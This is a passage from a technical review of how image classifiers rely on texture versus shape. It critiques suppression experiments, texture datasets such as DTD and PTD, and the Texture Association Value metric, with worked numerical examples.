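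$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{filtered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With four classes, chance is 25%, so a fall from 85% to 55% gives (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 50%.

On everyday photographs, disrupting shape lowered accuracy by far the most, while reducing texture with the bilateral filter had little effect. Results varied more on medical images. Removing colour greatly lowered accuracy for most of the medical networks, but not for the one that classifies chest X-rays, which are already grey. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells, and only a little on retinas and skin lesions.

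Texture reliance was highest in remote sensing, where the filter lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets. Many remote sensing classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are nearly textures themselves. An image of a wheat field still looks like a wheat field after its pieces are shuffled, which may be why disrupting shape lowered accuracy less than it did on everyday photographs.

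Part of the difference may come from training. In the main comparison, the medical and remote-sensing networks were trained from scratch, while most of the networks for everyday photographs were pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet too reduced the accuracy loss from suppressing texture or colour by up to 20%, though the overall pattern stayed much the same. The published filter checks also cover only ImageNet photographs. The same filter could remove more texture from a finely detailed aerial image than from a photograph of a dog.

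Smoothing can also miss some of the patterns that networks use in such domains. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks in texture-driven domains base most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual variation across the picture), although finer components predict the class better. Removing some of the low-frequency components from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10% on pictures like those in training and by up to 40% on pictures from shifted conditions. A smoothing filter leaves broad variation nearly intact, so a network that depends on a coarse texture could lose little accuracy in the test.

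### Half the texture against most of the shape

The claim that CNNs rely on shape more than texture is based on comparing 28% with 80%. But the bilateral filter removed only about half of the texture measure, while the 6×6 shuffle removed over 80% of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

The scores are also unreliable measures of how much of a cue a manipulation removes. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved a picture five pixels sideways. Its shape scores fell sharply, though the object's shape had not changed, because both measures compare edges at fixed positions. Shuffling moves nearly every edge, even those of a beak that stays whole inside one piece, so the shape score of 0.18 probably overstates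 how much local shape the shuffle destroys.

By contrast, the texture score of 1.00 for shuffling is too high. Neither texture measure is suited to patterns much wider than 20 pixels, so shuffling can break up broad stripes without lowering the score. Because the score is capped at 1, it also doesn't reflect any fine detail that shuffling adds along the seams.

Those seams lower accuracy by themselves. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying two-pixel-wide seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8×8 grid, the plain ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with real shuffling. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55% and 34%, so the seams alone reproduced about two thirds of its loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%. They reasonably conclude that seams cannot explain the whole effect, and point out that the copied seams also interrupt contours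 a little. Still, sensitivity to seams can account for much of what looks like reliance on local shape.

The choice of photographs matters too. The team mostly used those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, adding some airplanes, knives and ovens by hand. These pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still answer correctly. When Burgert and colleagues ran the filters on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture, compared with 80% in the main experiment. The finer classes may explain some of that drop, since fur can help distinguish two breeds of dog. Reliance on local shape was still greater, with only 24% of accuracy kept after shuffling, and 88% of classes lost more from shuffling than from smoothing. Reliance on local shape was unusually low for some classes, including zebras, stone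 walls and guacamole.

Other checks support the original ranking. Dropping the 50% threshold and taking the most probable class raised the plain ResNet-50's figures to 84% for texture and 36% for local shape, still a large gap. Networks also did better on images with only shape left than on images with only texture left, with colour removed from both. However, neither check makes the amount of texture removed equal to the amount of shape removed.

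Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them and can introduce artefacts. They also warn that some training methods resemble the test. The modern ResNet-50 training recipe, for example, pastes rectangles from one picture into another and erases random regions, so the network's better score may partly reflect practice with broken-up pictures. The human results come from brief glimpses and a short list of classes.

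Even with these objections, the experiment shows that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training depends heavily on how details fit together over a few dozen pixels. The network also loses a considerable share of its accuracy, 20% to 38%, when about half the texture measure remains. The experiment cannot show whether it depends more on texture or on how details fit together.

### Stripes on squares and dots on circles

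In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) also criticizes incomplete texture removal, among other things. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture, and that more data will not fix this.

The supporting experiment uses pictures simple enough to separate the two cues almost completely. Each is 28×28 pixels and contains either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Shape and texture always go together in the 5,000 training pictures, so a network can solve the task with either. Kayyam trained each network from scratch ten times, without altering the pictures to discourage one cue, and tested it under four conditions:

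- Shape and texture match, as in training.
- They conflict, as in a square filled with dots.
- Texture fills the whole picture, with no object outline.
- The shape appears with its texture neutralised.

Accuracy was nearly perfect when the cues matched and fell sharply when they conflicted, because the networks answered according to texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests gave consistent results. Kayyam reports similar results on small images of handwritten digits and clothing with added textures.

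The experiment shows that a network can learn to use texture even when shape would have worked equally well. The claim about architecture is much weaker. Besides a CNN, Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no filters and no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. These networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Convolution is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, and the task itself may favour texture.

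A square ten pixels wide covers 100 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 79, so the two differ by only about five pixels in each corner, while the difference between stripes and dots is visible almost anywhere inside the object. Kayyam's texture-only pictures make texture an even stronger cue by spreading it over the whole frame, although texture also outweighed shape in the conflict pictures, where it stayed inside the object.

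Evidence from larger pictures and networks also suggests that architecture is not the only cause of texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained CNNs on pictures with conflicting shape and texture and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Among ImageNet-trained networks, architecture and training objective each had a small but significant effect on texture bias. The networks mostly followed texture under every architecture and objective tested, so Kayyam is right that the tendency is widespread.

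Kayyam made a CNN rely more on shape in the square-and-circle task by changing only its architecture, so that fewer units could be active at once. The improvement did not carry over to the digits and clothing, and Kayyam offers it only as a proof of principle.

The toy pictures also provide little evidence about the central finding of Burgert and colleagues, because a plain square has only edges and corners, while a real bird has a beak, an eye and feet, any of which can identify it without the full outline. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the paper behind the slides, acknowledges that networks respond to local contours but does not count this as genuine shape understanding, which it says must involve the relations that make up a whole object. The two sides therefore partly agree about how ImageNet networks behave but disagree about whether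 to call it shape.

### Comparing at equal doses

To make shape and texture suppression comparable, Jiang and colleagues measure how much each filter blurs the distinction between classes. They describe every picture by the strength of its brightness and colour variation at several scales, in 21 regions. They then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 classes in unfiltered pictures, and compute

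$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between classes}}{\text{scatter within classes}}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{filtered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Scatter between classes grows as the class averages move apart, and scatter within classes grows as pictures lie farther from their own class average. If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25, which means the filter has removed a quarter of the separation.

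The team used Gaussian blur to remove texture and replaced shuffling with a smooth warp that bends the picture without creating seams. They applied both at many strengths to 800 photographs chosen using Burgert and colleagues' protocol. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses the earlier ranking.

The choice of filters contributed to the reversal. At one fixed setting, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept only 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, even though warping removed 88% of the shape measure and blur removed only 65% of the texture measure. Gaussian blur also softens outlines, so some of the accuracy lost under blur comes from damage to shape.

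SDI also has weaknesses. Image changes that do equal damage to these handmade measurements may not do equal damage to the information a network uses. Jiang and colleagues also fit the class-separating combinations to the same 800 clean pictures that supply the baseline, using up to 512 numbers per picture. This could make the baseline unrealistically good, so that even a harmless change would reduce the measured separation. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and they limit their conclusion to the filters, networks and pictures they tested.

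Even with an imperfect measure, testing several strengths is more informative than testing one. Suppose a researcher applies a smoothing filter and a warp at three strengths each.

| Filter | SDI | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak smoothing | 0.10 | 96% |
| Medium smoothing | 0.30 | 80% |
| Strong smoothing | 0.40 | 66% |
| Weak warp | 0.20 | 92% |
| Medium warp | 0.40 | 78% |
| Strong warp | 0.80 | 30% |

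At equal SDI, suppressing texture lowers accuracy more than the warp does wherever the two curves overlap, from 0.20 to 0.40. At an SDI of 0.40, the network keeps 66% under smoothing and 78% under the warp. At 0.30, it keeps 80% under smoothing, while a straight line between the weak and medium warps gives 85%. Comparing medium smoothing (80%) with the strong warp (30%) makes the network appear to rely mostly on shape, but the strong warp did far more damage to the classes. Its SDI is above 0.40, where there is no smoothing result to compare, so it isn't evidence of reliance on either shape or texture.

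The researcher still has to check what each filter removed. If strong smoothing also lowered the shape measure by a third, as Gaussian blur did for Burgert and colleagues, some of the 34% loss comes from softened outlines. A five-pixel shift is also a useful control. If it noticeably raises the SDI while accuracy stays the same, the SDI is responding to changes that do not affect the network's performance.

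## How texture collections are made and what they leave out

A tester can show a classifier texture alone, such as scales or weave filling the frame, instead of removing texture from a photograph. The tester then records which objects the classifier names. Each texture needs a reliable label so the tester can tell what the classifier responded to. No recognisable object should be in view, because a classifier that answers "teapot" to a photograph of a cracked teapot may not be using the cracks. The pictures under each label should vary so that the result does not depend on a single odd one, and there must be enough of them to estimate how often the classifier gives each answer.

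### Surfaces, materials and describing words

The oldest collections show particular surfaces. Brodatz (1966), which comes from an album of grey photographs, has one picture of each of 111 textures. CUReT (1999) contains laboratory photographs of 61 materials under changing light and from changing angles. KTH-TIPS (2004) shows ten of the same materials, varying the light and angle and also photographing them from nine distances. The Flickr Material Database (FMD) instead gathers web photographs of many different things made of materials such as glass, leather and wood. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), which uses adjectives such as "striped" and "cobwebbed" as labels, whatever the material.

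| Collection | What a label names | Recognisable objects | Variety within a label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | One of 47 adjectives | In some labels, mostly | Wide | 5,640 (120 per label) |
| FMD | One of 10 materials | Often | Wide | 1,000 (100 per label) |
| CUReT | One of 61 surfaces | No | Mainly light and angle | 5,612 (92 per label) |
| KTH-TIPS | One of 10 surfaces | No | Light, angle and distance | 810 (81 per label) |
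| Brodatz | One of 111 surfaces | Some | None | 111 (1 per label) |

A texture collection can contain many images of only a few physical samples. KTH-TIPS2-b, a later extension of KTH-TIPS, has 4,752 pictures of just 44 samples, four of each of 11 materials. Researchers therefore often split it by sample. *FLEX-LBP* (2026), which tests a method for recognising textures, trains on three samples of each material and tests on the fourth. The same study uses some very specialised collections, including one with six pictures of each of 38 classes of wood flooring. T1K+, which *Texture Image Classification Using DWT AlexNet Feature Fusion and Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a recent benchmark for colour textures, is broader, with more than 1,000 classes.

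Material labels cannot replace pattern labels. Marble may or may not be veined, and leaves can be veined too. In *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015), Cimpoi and colleagues checked which of DTD's 47 words apply to each FMD photograph. On average, knowing the material removed about 14% of the uncertainty about whether a given word applied, while knowing whether the word applied removed only about 0.5% of the uncertainty about the material. (The paper reports these two figures the other way round, which is mathematically impossible. There is at most 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a word applies and 3.3 bits about which of ten equally common materials is shown, so the information they share must be a larger fraction of the uncertainty about the word.) Combinations of words predict materials better, but FMD is too small to show by how much.

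Lin, Sharma and Pappas (2022) gathered 2,953 pictures for *Texture Representation via Analysis and Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks*. The texture looks the same throughout each picture, and each picture is large enough for 20 to 50 separate crops of 256×256 pixels. Every crop had to contain at least five repetitions of the pattern's basic element in each direction, so an element can be no more than about 51 pixels wide. The researchers rejected DTD and FMD because the pictures in those collections show several textured objects, and CUReT and KTH-TIPS because they had too little variety or pictures too small to crop repeatedly.

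These rules keep most objects out, but they also exclude broad patterns. Lin and colleagues wanted the pictures for training an image generator, which doesn't need texture names, but someone testing a classifier does. Even the old surface collections contain pictures that would fail the uniformity rule. *Development of the NBT-53 Texture Library for the Study of Texture Semantics* asked people how uniform 112 Brodatz-based textures looked, and only 62 passed.

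### How 98 words became 47

DTD comes closest to what a tester needs because its labels are general and its photographs are varied. Its words come from *The Texture Lexicon* (Bhushan, Rao and Lohse, 1997), in which people grouped 98 English texture words by similarity. The words fell into eleven clusters, and three contrasts accounted for most of the differences: repetitive or not, linear or circular, and simple or complex. A second experiment measured how strongly texture words and texture pictures are associated. The coefficient, which is 0 when there is no association, was 0.63 for words given pictures and 0.56 for pictures given words.

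DTD labels textures with adjectives, so its labels leave out textures that people usually name with a noun. Familiar textures such as elephant skin, wood grain, fur and feathers have no label of their own, even though fur and feathers cover many of the animals in ImageNet.

Cimpoi and colleagues then dropped words from the list that have more to do with touch or surface shape, such as "corrugated". But corrugated iron is easy to recognise in a photograph, and the rule was hard to apply consistently, since "bumpy", "grooved" and "pleated" all stayed. They also dropped subjective words such as "messy", which do not correspond to clear visual features. Dropping these subjective words makes labelling more reliable, but it probably also excludes irregular textures, such as tangled undergrowth, that have no clearer name.

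Finally, they merged near-synonyms. "Coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed" became one label, so a tester can't use the labels alone to find out whether a network treats coils and corkscrews differently. But they kept some finer distinctions, with separate labels for "dotted" and "polka-dotted", and for "lined", "striped" and "banded".

### Picking the photographs

Cimpoi and colleagues searched Google and Flickr for examples of the 47 words and downloaded about 100,000 images. Paid online workers discarded images that were poor, watermarked or not almost entirely filled by texture. Three workers then voted on whether each remaining image fit its word, using a dictionary definition and examples that did and did not fit. For each word, the team checked about 200 of the top-rated images by hand and kept 120.

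These steps exclude more textures. A search for "scaly" finds pictures that someone has described as scaly, but a person who photographs a snake is more likely to write "snake". The rule that a texture must fill the frame tends to exclude those found mainly on small or strongly curved objects. Voting favours typical examples over borderline ones.

DTD also doesn't show how common each texture is, because it has 120 images for every word. For another experiment, Cimpoi and colleagues looked for DTD's words in OpenSurfaces, a collection of ordinary photographs in which people have outlined the materials. Only 11 of the 47 words applied to at least 100 of the 53,915 outlined regions. These included "checkered", "marbled" and "wrinkled", but not "cobwebbed", "scaly" or "honeycombed". A result averaged over all 47 words therefore gives a lot of weight to textures that are rare in such photographs.

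The labels also overlap. Each photograph has one key word, but a striped shirt can also be wrinkled. Having five people check every photograph for all the other words would have taken more than a million judgements, so the team checked only 12 photographs per word against the full list and used them to estimate which words tend to occur together. For the remaining photographs, people checked only the likely words, roughly ten per photograph. Cimpoi and colleagues estimate that this method found every applicable word for at least 75% of photographs and missed about one applicable word in four for another 20% of them.

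Many studies use only the key word for each image. If the key word is "striped" and a network responds to the wrinkles in a striped shirt, the tester will attribute the response to the stripes. Fuller labels, which name other textures in the image, can reveal some of these cases but not all.

### Strawberries, faces and red dots

Wu, Timm and Maji (2020), in *Describing Textures using Natural Language*, give a rough measure of how much detail is lost by reducing descriptions to DTD's 47 words. They showed each DTD photograph and its label to five people and asked for a description of at least five words. After removing irrelevant answers, they had 24,697 descriptions of 5,369 photographs, containing 22,435 different phrases. In the 60% of the data set aside for training, 655 of these phrases, about 14 times the number of labels, occurred at least ten times. On average, the descriptions of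 a photograph contained about 12 of these frequent phrases.

DTD does not therefore contain 655 textures, since many of the phrases describe colour, material or the shape of the elements, and some mean nearly the same thing. But the phrases do record differences that the labels leave out, such as the colour of the dots in a dotted pattern. If a network predicted "ladybird" only when the dots were red, averaging over all the images labelled "dotted" would mix that response with its responses to dots of every other colour. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about "braided", which covers photographs that would have been in quite different classes in an older collection.

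Wu and colleagues also found that many of the photographs show objects. They removed every "freckled" and "potholed" photograph because most showed faces or roads and the descriptions contained few texture terms. They had to delete comments about strawberries from descriptions of waffles. If a classifier names a breakfast food for a "waffled" photograph, it may have recognised the food rather than the texture.

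For some purposes this is an advantage. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) chose DTD partly because its photographs have meaningful content. They compared how a CNN and three vision transformers represent different kinds of image. The CNN's representations were most similar to the transformers' for photographs of objects, less similar for DTD photographs, and least similar for random noise and artificial textures made from the DTD photographs. Recognisable content may be one reason DTD falls in between, but the artificial textures are also simpler, and some have no colour.

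More texture words would not necessarily produce better labels. For *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color* (2024), Brown and Lindsey had 16 people sort 99 physical samples into groups and name what each group had in common. The people who sorted by texture largely agreed on the groups but used 100 different terms for them. Any two of them chose the same term for only 11.7% of the samples, compared with 87.4% among those who sorted by colour. Some terms, such as "woven", covered several different textures.

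Only eleven people sorted by texture alone, and the samples included glitter and holographic surfaces, which look different in a photograph. DTD's workers also had the easier task of judging whether a given word fitted, rather than thinking of one. Still, people can apparently tell apart many textures that they do not name consistently, so a collection organised by single words will mix some of them together.

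### Textures made to order

Hoak and McDaniel (2024) generated images instead of searching for photographs. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* describes their Prompted Textures Dataset (PTD), made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022. They took DTD's 47 words and added nine from other lists: flaky, chapped, hairy, leathery, feathered, spiky, fluffy, ribbed and wavy. These additions fill the gap for fur and feathers and bring back some of the tactile words that DTD excludes, since "ribbed" is close in meaning to "corrugated".

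Each prompt combines a texture word with up to four others, for artistic style, arrangement, colour effect and colour, as in "impressionistic randomized vivid red striped texture". Hoak and McDaniel used every combination and state a total of 96,768 prompts. The words they list give only 48,384 (56 × 4 × 3 × 9 × 8), but the image counts elsewhere in the paper imply six arrangement options, counting "none", so the list of three is probably incomplete. They generated five images per prompt, or 483,840 in all.

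Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares each image with a secret list of words for explicit content and replaces any image that is too similar to them with a black square. Hoak and McDaniel report that it flagged up to 60% of the texture images, although they saw nothing explicit in any they examined. Nearly every prompt containing "paisley" produced at least one flagged image.

The team kept generating images until each prompt had five that passed the filter. By then the filter had flagged 133,857 images, or 22% of all those generated, so the 60% presumably describes an early stage or the worst-affected words. The flagged images tended to be smoother, duller and noisier than the others. Replacing them probably made the collection crisper and more colourful than the generator's normal output.

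To filter for quality, the team used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each image fitted its prompt, then discarded the lowest-scoring quarter for each texture word. This left 362,880 images, or 6,480 per word, in the first version of PTD. The current version uses three quality filters, one of which favours images with more high-frequency content, and has 246,285 images.

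To check the results, nine people each rated 100 unfiltered images from 1 to 5, and the team compared the average for all 900 with the average for those that passed the filters. The average rating was 3.87 for all the images, 3.94 for those that passed the first version's filter, and 4.00 for those that passed the current three. The high-frequency filter accounted for only 0.02 of the increase. Discarding a similar number of images at random could easily change the average by as much.

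Hoak and McDaniel also asked participants to rate how well each image matched its description. The first version's filter raised the average rating from 3.56 to 3.66. Participants were given the description, and judging a match is easier than naming the texture themselves. Neither question was about whether the image contained a recognisable object.

That omission affects how to interpret PTD's Inception scores. The Inception score, a standard measure for generated images, is high when an object classifier gives confident answers that differ from image to image. PTD's scores were much higher than DTD's, reaching 9.02. Hoak and McDaniel think this shows that classifiers can respond confidently to texture alone. They cite the human ratings as evidence that the images do not contain objects, but the ratings cannot establish that. Before using PTD, a tester should have people mark any objects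 in a sample of its images.

Studies of texture-object associations have used both collections. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (Hoak and McDaniel) used DTD, and the later *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) used the 362,880-image version of PTD. The current version of PTD is about a third smaller and filtered differently, so repeating the second study with it could give somewhat different scores.

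### What a larger collection fixes

PTD largely solves the problem of numbers. Suppose a network answers "honeycomb" to 16 of DTD's 120 scaly photographs, or 13%, which is close to what Hoak and McDaniel found for ResNet-50. The standard error of a share *p* based on *n* independent images is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 3.1 percentage points here. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 19%. With 6,480 images, the range would be less than one point either way.

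However, that range applies only to scales as Stable Diffusion draws them. If the generator usually makes scales large, shiny and regular, another million images will make the estimate more precise only for scales of that kind. KTH-TIPS2-b, with its 44 pieces of material, has a smaller version of the same problem. A tester can check for it by repeating the experiment with DTD, or with images from a different generator, and seeing whether the shares agree.

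Unlike DTD, the prompts also combine every colour with every texture, so a tester can compare a network's responses to red and blue stripes and see how much they depend on colour. The artistic styles are less useful, because half the original prompts ask for impressionist or minimal images, which are unlike most ImageNet photographs.

CLIP may narrow the variety again. Stable Diffusion, the safety filter and the quality filter all use it, so textures that CLIP handles poorly could be lost at several points. Among the lowest-scoring combinations were "veined" and "gauzy" with "muted" or "earthy". The first version's cut removed the lowest-scoring quarter of images for each texture word, so veined images stayed in the collection, but many of the faintest were probably removed. Images that CLIP scored higher also matched their descriptions better in the human ratings. This supports using CLIP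 to remove bad images, but it does not show that the remaining images are as varied as the original set.

The vocabulary has hardly grown, since 47 of the 56 words come from DTD, with the same gaps and overlaps. Hoak and McDaniel point out that anyone can add terms such as "elephant skin" or "wood grain" to the prompts. This makes a known gap easy to fill, but someone still has to notice the gap and find words that the generator can turn into the right texture. Otherwise, a test may misattribute a network's response to the nearest labeled texture.

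The high-frequency filter is harder to justify. It suits Burgert and colleagues' definition of texture but may remove broad stripes and soft stains, which other definitions include. If a test on the filtered images found that classifiers respond mainly to fine detail, part of that result could come from the filter. Since the filter added only 0.02 to the average rating, it is safer to leave it out, or at least to run the test with and without it.

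## Finding which textures a classifier ties to which objects

A tester can find out which textures a classifier ties to which objects by running it on a labelled texture collection and counting its predictions for each texture. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel ran ResNet-50 on all 5,640 photographs in DTD and recorded the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each one. The strength of an association is the share of a texture's photographs that the network assigns to a class. If the network classifies 30 of the 120 dotted photographs as "bib", the association between dots and bibs is 25%.

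Running an ImageNet classifier on DTD's texture photographs can reveal links between textures and objects that people would not expect, because nobody has to pair them beforehand. The cue-conflict test uses pairings people already know, such as elephants with elephant skin, so it can't find these links. Even when a DTD label such as "bumpy" doesn't suggest any particular ImageNet class, the network still has to assign those photographs to one.

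### Honeycombs, bibs and scales

The table gives some of the results in percent. ResNet-152 is a deeper relative of ResNet-50.

| Texture | ResNet-50's three most common answers | ResNet-152's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb 73.1, chain mail 7.1, velvet 2.7 | honeycomb 75.3 |
| Cobwebbed | spider web 65.5, poncho 4.6, radio telescope 4.6 | spider web 69.1 |
| Striped | zebra 38.1, tiger 16.9, velvet 9.3 | zebra 42.6 |
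| Knitted | dishrag 33.1, wool 23.9, cardigan 18.8 | dishrag 41.7 |
| Dotted | bib 24.8, shower curtain 14.8, wallet 9.7 | bib 41.5 |
| Polka-dotted | bib 24.7, Windsor tie 12.5, wallet 8.9 | bib 34.0 |
| Paisley | velvet 22.3, wool 11.2, shower curtain 10.3 | velvet 23.5 |
| Meshed | chainlink fence 14.8, honeycomb 14.0, window screen 13.7 | window screen 19.8 |
| Scaly | honeycomb 13.5, tile roof 7.1, wool 6.1 | honeycomb 9.4 |
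| Freckled | lipstick 10.4, seat belt 8.3, Band Aid 6.4 | lipstick 12.0 |
| Smeared | mask 5.7, velvet 5.4, jellyfish 4.1 | paintbrush 5.0 |

Some associations are strong and expected, such as honeycombed textures with honeycombs. DTD's honeycombed photographs also show other things, such as bathroom tiles, so Hoak and McDaniel take the 73% as a sign that the network mostly uses texture for these pictures, rather than colour or shape.

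The association between dots and bibs is strong but unexpected. Hoak and McDaniel found dotted bibs in ImageNet, which suggests that the network learned a bias in its training data. This is plausible, but a quick look at one class can't show that dots are more common on bibs than on ties or shower curtains. Counting the dotted items in a random sample from each class would test this.

Some expected associations are missing, such as the one between scaly textures and fish or reptiles. Hoak and McDaniel suggest that the scales in the training photographs were too alike for the network to learn scales in general, or that it recognises these animals by shape or colour.

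This absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three classes listed for scaly textures account for only 27% of the photographs. ImageNet has dozens of fish and reptile classes, and the network could have assigned 3% of the photographs to each of ten snake classes without any of them reaching the top three. Adding up the shares for all the snake, lizard and fish classes would show whether the link is missing or just divided among many classes.

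### Velvet and other default answers

Most of the associations are weak. For the median texture, ResNet-50's most common answer covers only 15% of the photographs. The samples are also small. With 120 photographs, a share of 25% has a 95% range of about 8 percentage points either way. The printed shares are not exact multiples of 1/120, so some rows are probably based on fewer photographs and have wider ranges. The order of answers within a row can therefore be meaningless. For meshed textures, ResNet-50's three answers are about one percentage point apart, and ResNet-152 gives the same three in the opposite order.

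A larger sample would not fix the problem with "velvet", which is among ResNet-50's three most common predictions for 19 of the 47 textures and the most common for paisley, wrinkled, stained, blotchy and marbled. These textures have little in common, so velvet may be the network's default prediction when a picture shows a surface and no clear object.

A tester can check for this by reading the table by object as well as by texture. ResNet-50 assigns 22.3% of paisley photographs to velvet, but these make up at most a tenth of all its velvet answers, based on the sum of velvet's listed shares and assuming equal numbers of photographs per texture. It assigns a similar share of dotted photographs, 24.8%, to bib. Dotted and polka-dotted photographs together may make up most of the bib answers, since the only other texture with "bib" in its top three is banded, at 7.9%.

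Honeycomb is also a common answer, ranking in the top three for seven textures, including waffled, meshed and porous. The network may give this answer to many patterns of small, closely packed cells, so the 13.5% for scaly photographs may be only weak evidence that it ties honeycomb to scales in particular.

Another problem is that many DTD photographs contain whole objects. The texture covers at least 90% of the surface in each photograph, according to *Describable Textures Dataset*, the collection's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. That rule excludes a small striped cup on a plain table, but not an object textured all over. A photograph labelled "cobwebbed" is likely to show an actual spider web, in which case a network that outputs "spider web" has identified the object correctly.

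The answers for freckled photographs are especially suspicious. Wu and colleagues found that most of these photographs show faces, and lipstick, seat belts and Band Aids all appear on or near people. The network may be responding to the face or skin, whether or not there are freckles.

To deal with this, the tester can have people mark every photograph that contains a recognisable object, then recalculate the shares without those photographs. If ResNet-50 still assigned about 73% of the honeycombed photographs to "honeycomb" after the photographs of real honeycombs were removed, Hoak and McDaniel's argument about texture would be much stronger.

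### The Texture Association Value, term by term

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak and colleagues introduced a score that lowers the value of default answers. The Texture Association Value (TAV) starts from the same counts. Let *N<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of images of texture *i* that the network assigns to object *j*. Two shares follow from it:

$$PT_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}, \qquad PO_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

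*PT*, the measure Hoak and McDaniel used, is the fraction of a texture's images that the network assigns to the object. *PO* is the fraction of all images assigned to the object that come from that texture. For the texture paisley and the object velvet, *PT* is 0.22 and *PO* is at most about 0.10.

The score also depends on how concentrated the answers are, which Hoak and colleagues measure with entropy. Entropy is 0 when everything falls on one option, and it grows as the shares spread more evenly over more options. They calculate it for each texture (*TH*) and each object (*OH*):

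$$TH_i = -\sum_j PT_{ij} \log PT_{ij}, \qquad OH_j = -\sum_i PO_{ij} \log PO_{ij}$$

Their reasoning is that a network that scatters a texture's images over many objects is close to guessing, and that an object associated with many textures has no strong link to any of them. They therefore multiply each share by one minus the matching entropy:

$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i) \times PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

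Suppose a tester shows a network 100 images of each of three textures and gets these counts.

| Texture | Zebra | Honeycomb | Velvet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Honeycombed | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Stained | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| All images | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The network assigns 80% of each texture's images to one main object, so *PT* is 0.80 for all three pairs. With natural logarithms, each texture's entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. The first half of the formula is therefore 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 for each pair, and only the second half differs.

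| Pair | *PO* | *OH* | *PO*(1 − *OH*) | TAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and zebra | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Honeycombed and honeycomb | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Stained and velvet | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Hoak and McDaniel's shares would rank the stained-velvet and striped-zebra pairs equally. TAV ranks stained-velvet far lower because the network also predicts "velvet" for the other two textures.

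TAV also depends on how the collection divides up its textures. Suppose half of a network's "bib" answers come from dotted images and half from polka-dotted ones. Then *PO*(1 − *OH*) is 0.50 × 0.31 = 0.15 for each texture. If the collection had a single label for both, this half of the score would be 1, more than six times higher, even though the network and its answers would be the same.

The list of objects has a similar effect. ResNet-50 assigned 76% of DTD's knitted photographs to dishrag, wool or cardigan, which is a strong response to knitting. But because ImageNet has several classes for knitted items, the predictions are split among them, which raises the texture's entropy and lowers the score for each texture-object pair.

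### The trap in the printed formula

The formula works as intended only if neither entropy exceeds 1, but entropy can be larger than that. With natural logarithms, an even spread over three options gives an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10, which makes one minus the entropy negative. If this happens for both the texture and the object, the product of the two negative numbers is positive, and the pair's score rises as the distributions become more spread out.

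If a classifier spreads a texture's images evenly over ten objects, and its predictions of an object come evenly from five textures, the entropy terms are 1 − 2.30 = −1.30 and 1 − 1.61 = −0.61, and their product is +0.79. A pair that splits evenly two ways on each side gets a smaller product, 0.31 × 0.31 = 0.09, even though it is less diffuse.

Dividing each entropy by its maximum solves the problem because the result always lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 objects and 56 textures, the maxima are ln 1000 = 6.91 for a texture and ln 56 = 4.03 for an object. The table compares the entropies before and after this division and includes an uneven case.

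| Pattern of answers | Entropy terms, as printed | TAV, as printed | Entropy terms, normalised | TAV, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture even over 10 objects, object even over 5 textures | 0.79 | 0.016 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| Even two-way split on each side | 0.09 | 0.024 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Half on the pair, the rest scattered over 50 other objects and 10 other textures | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

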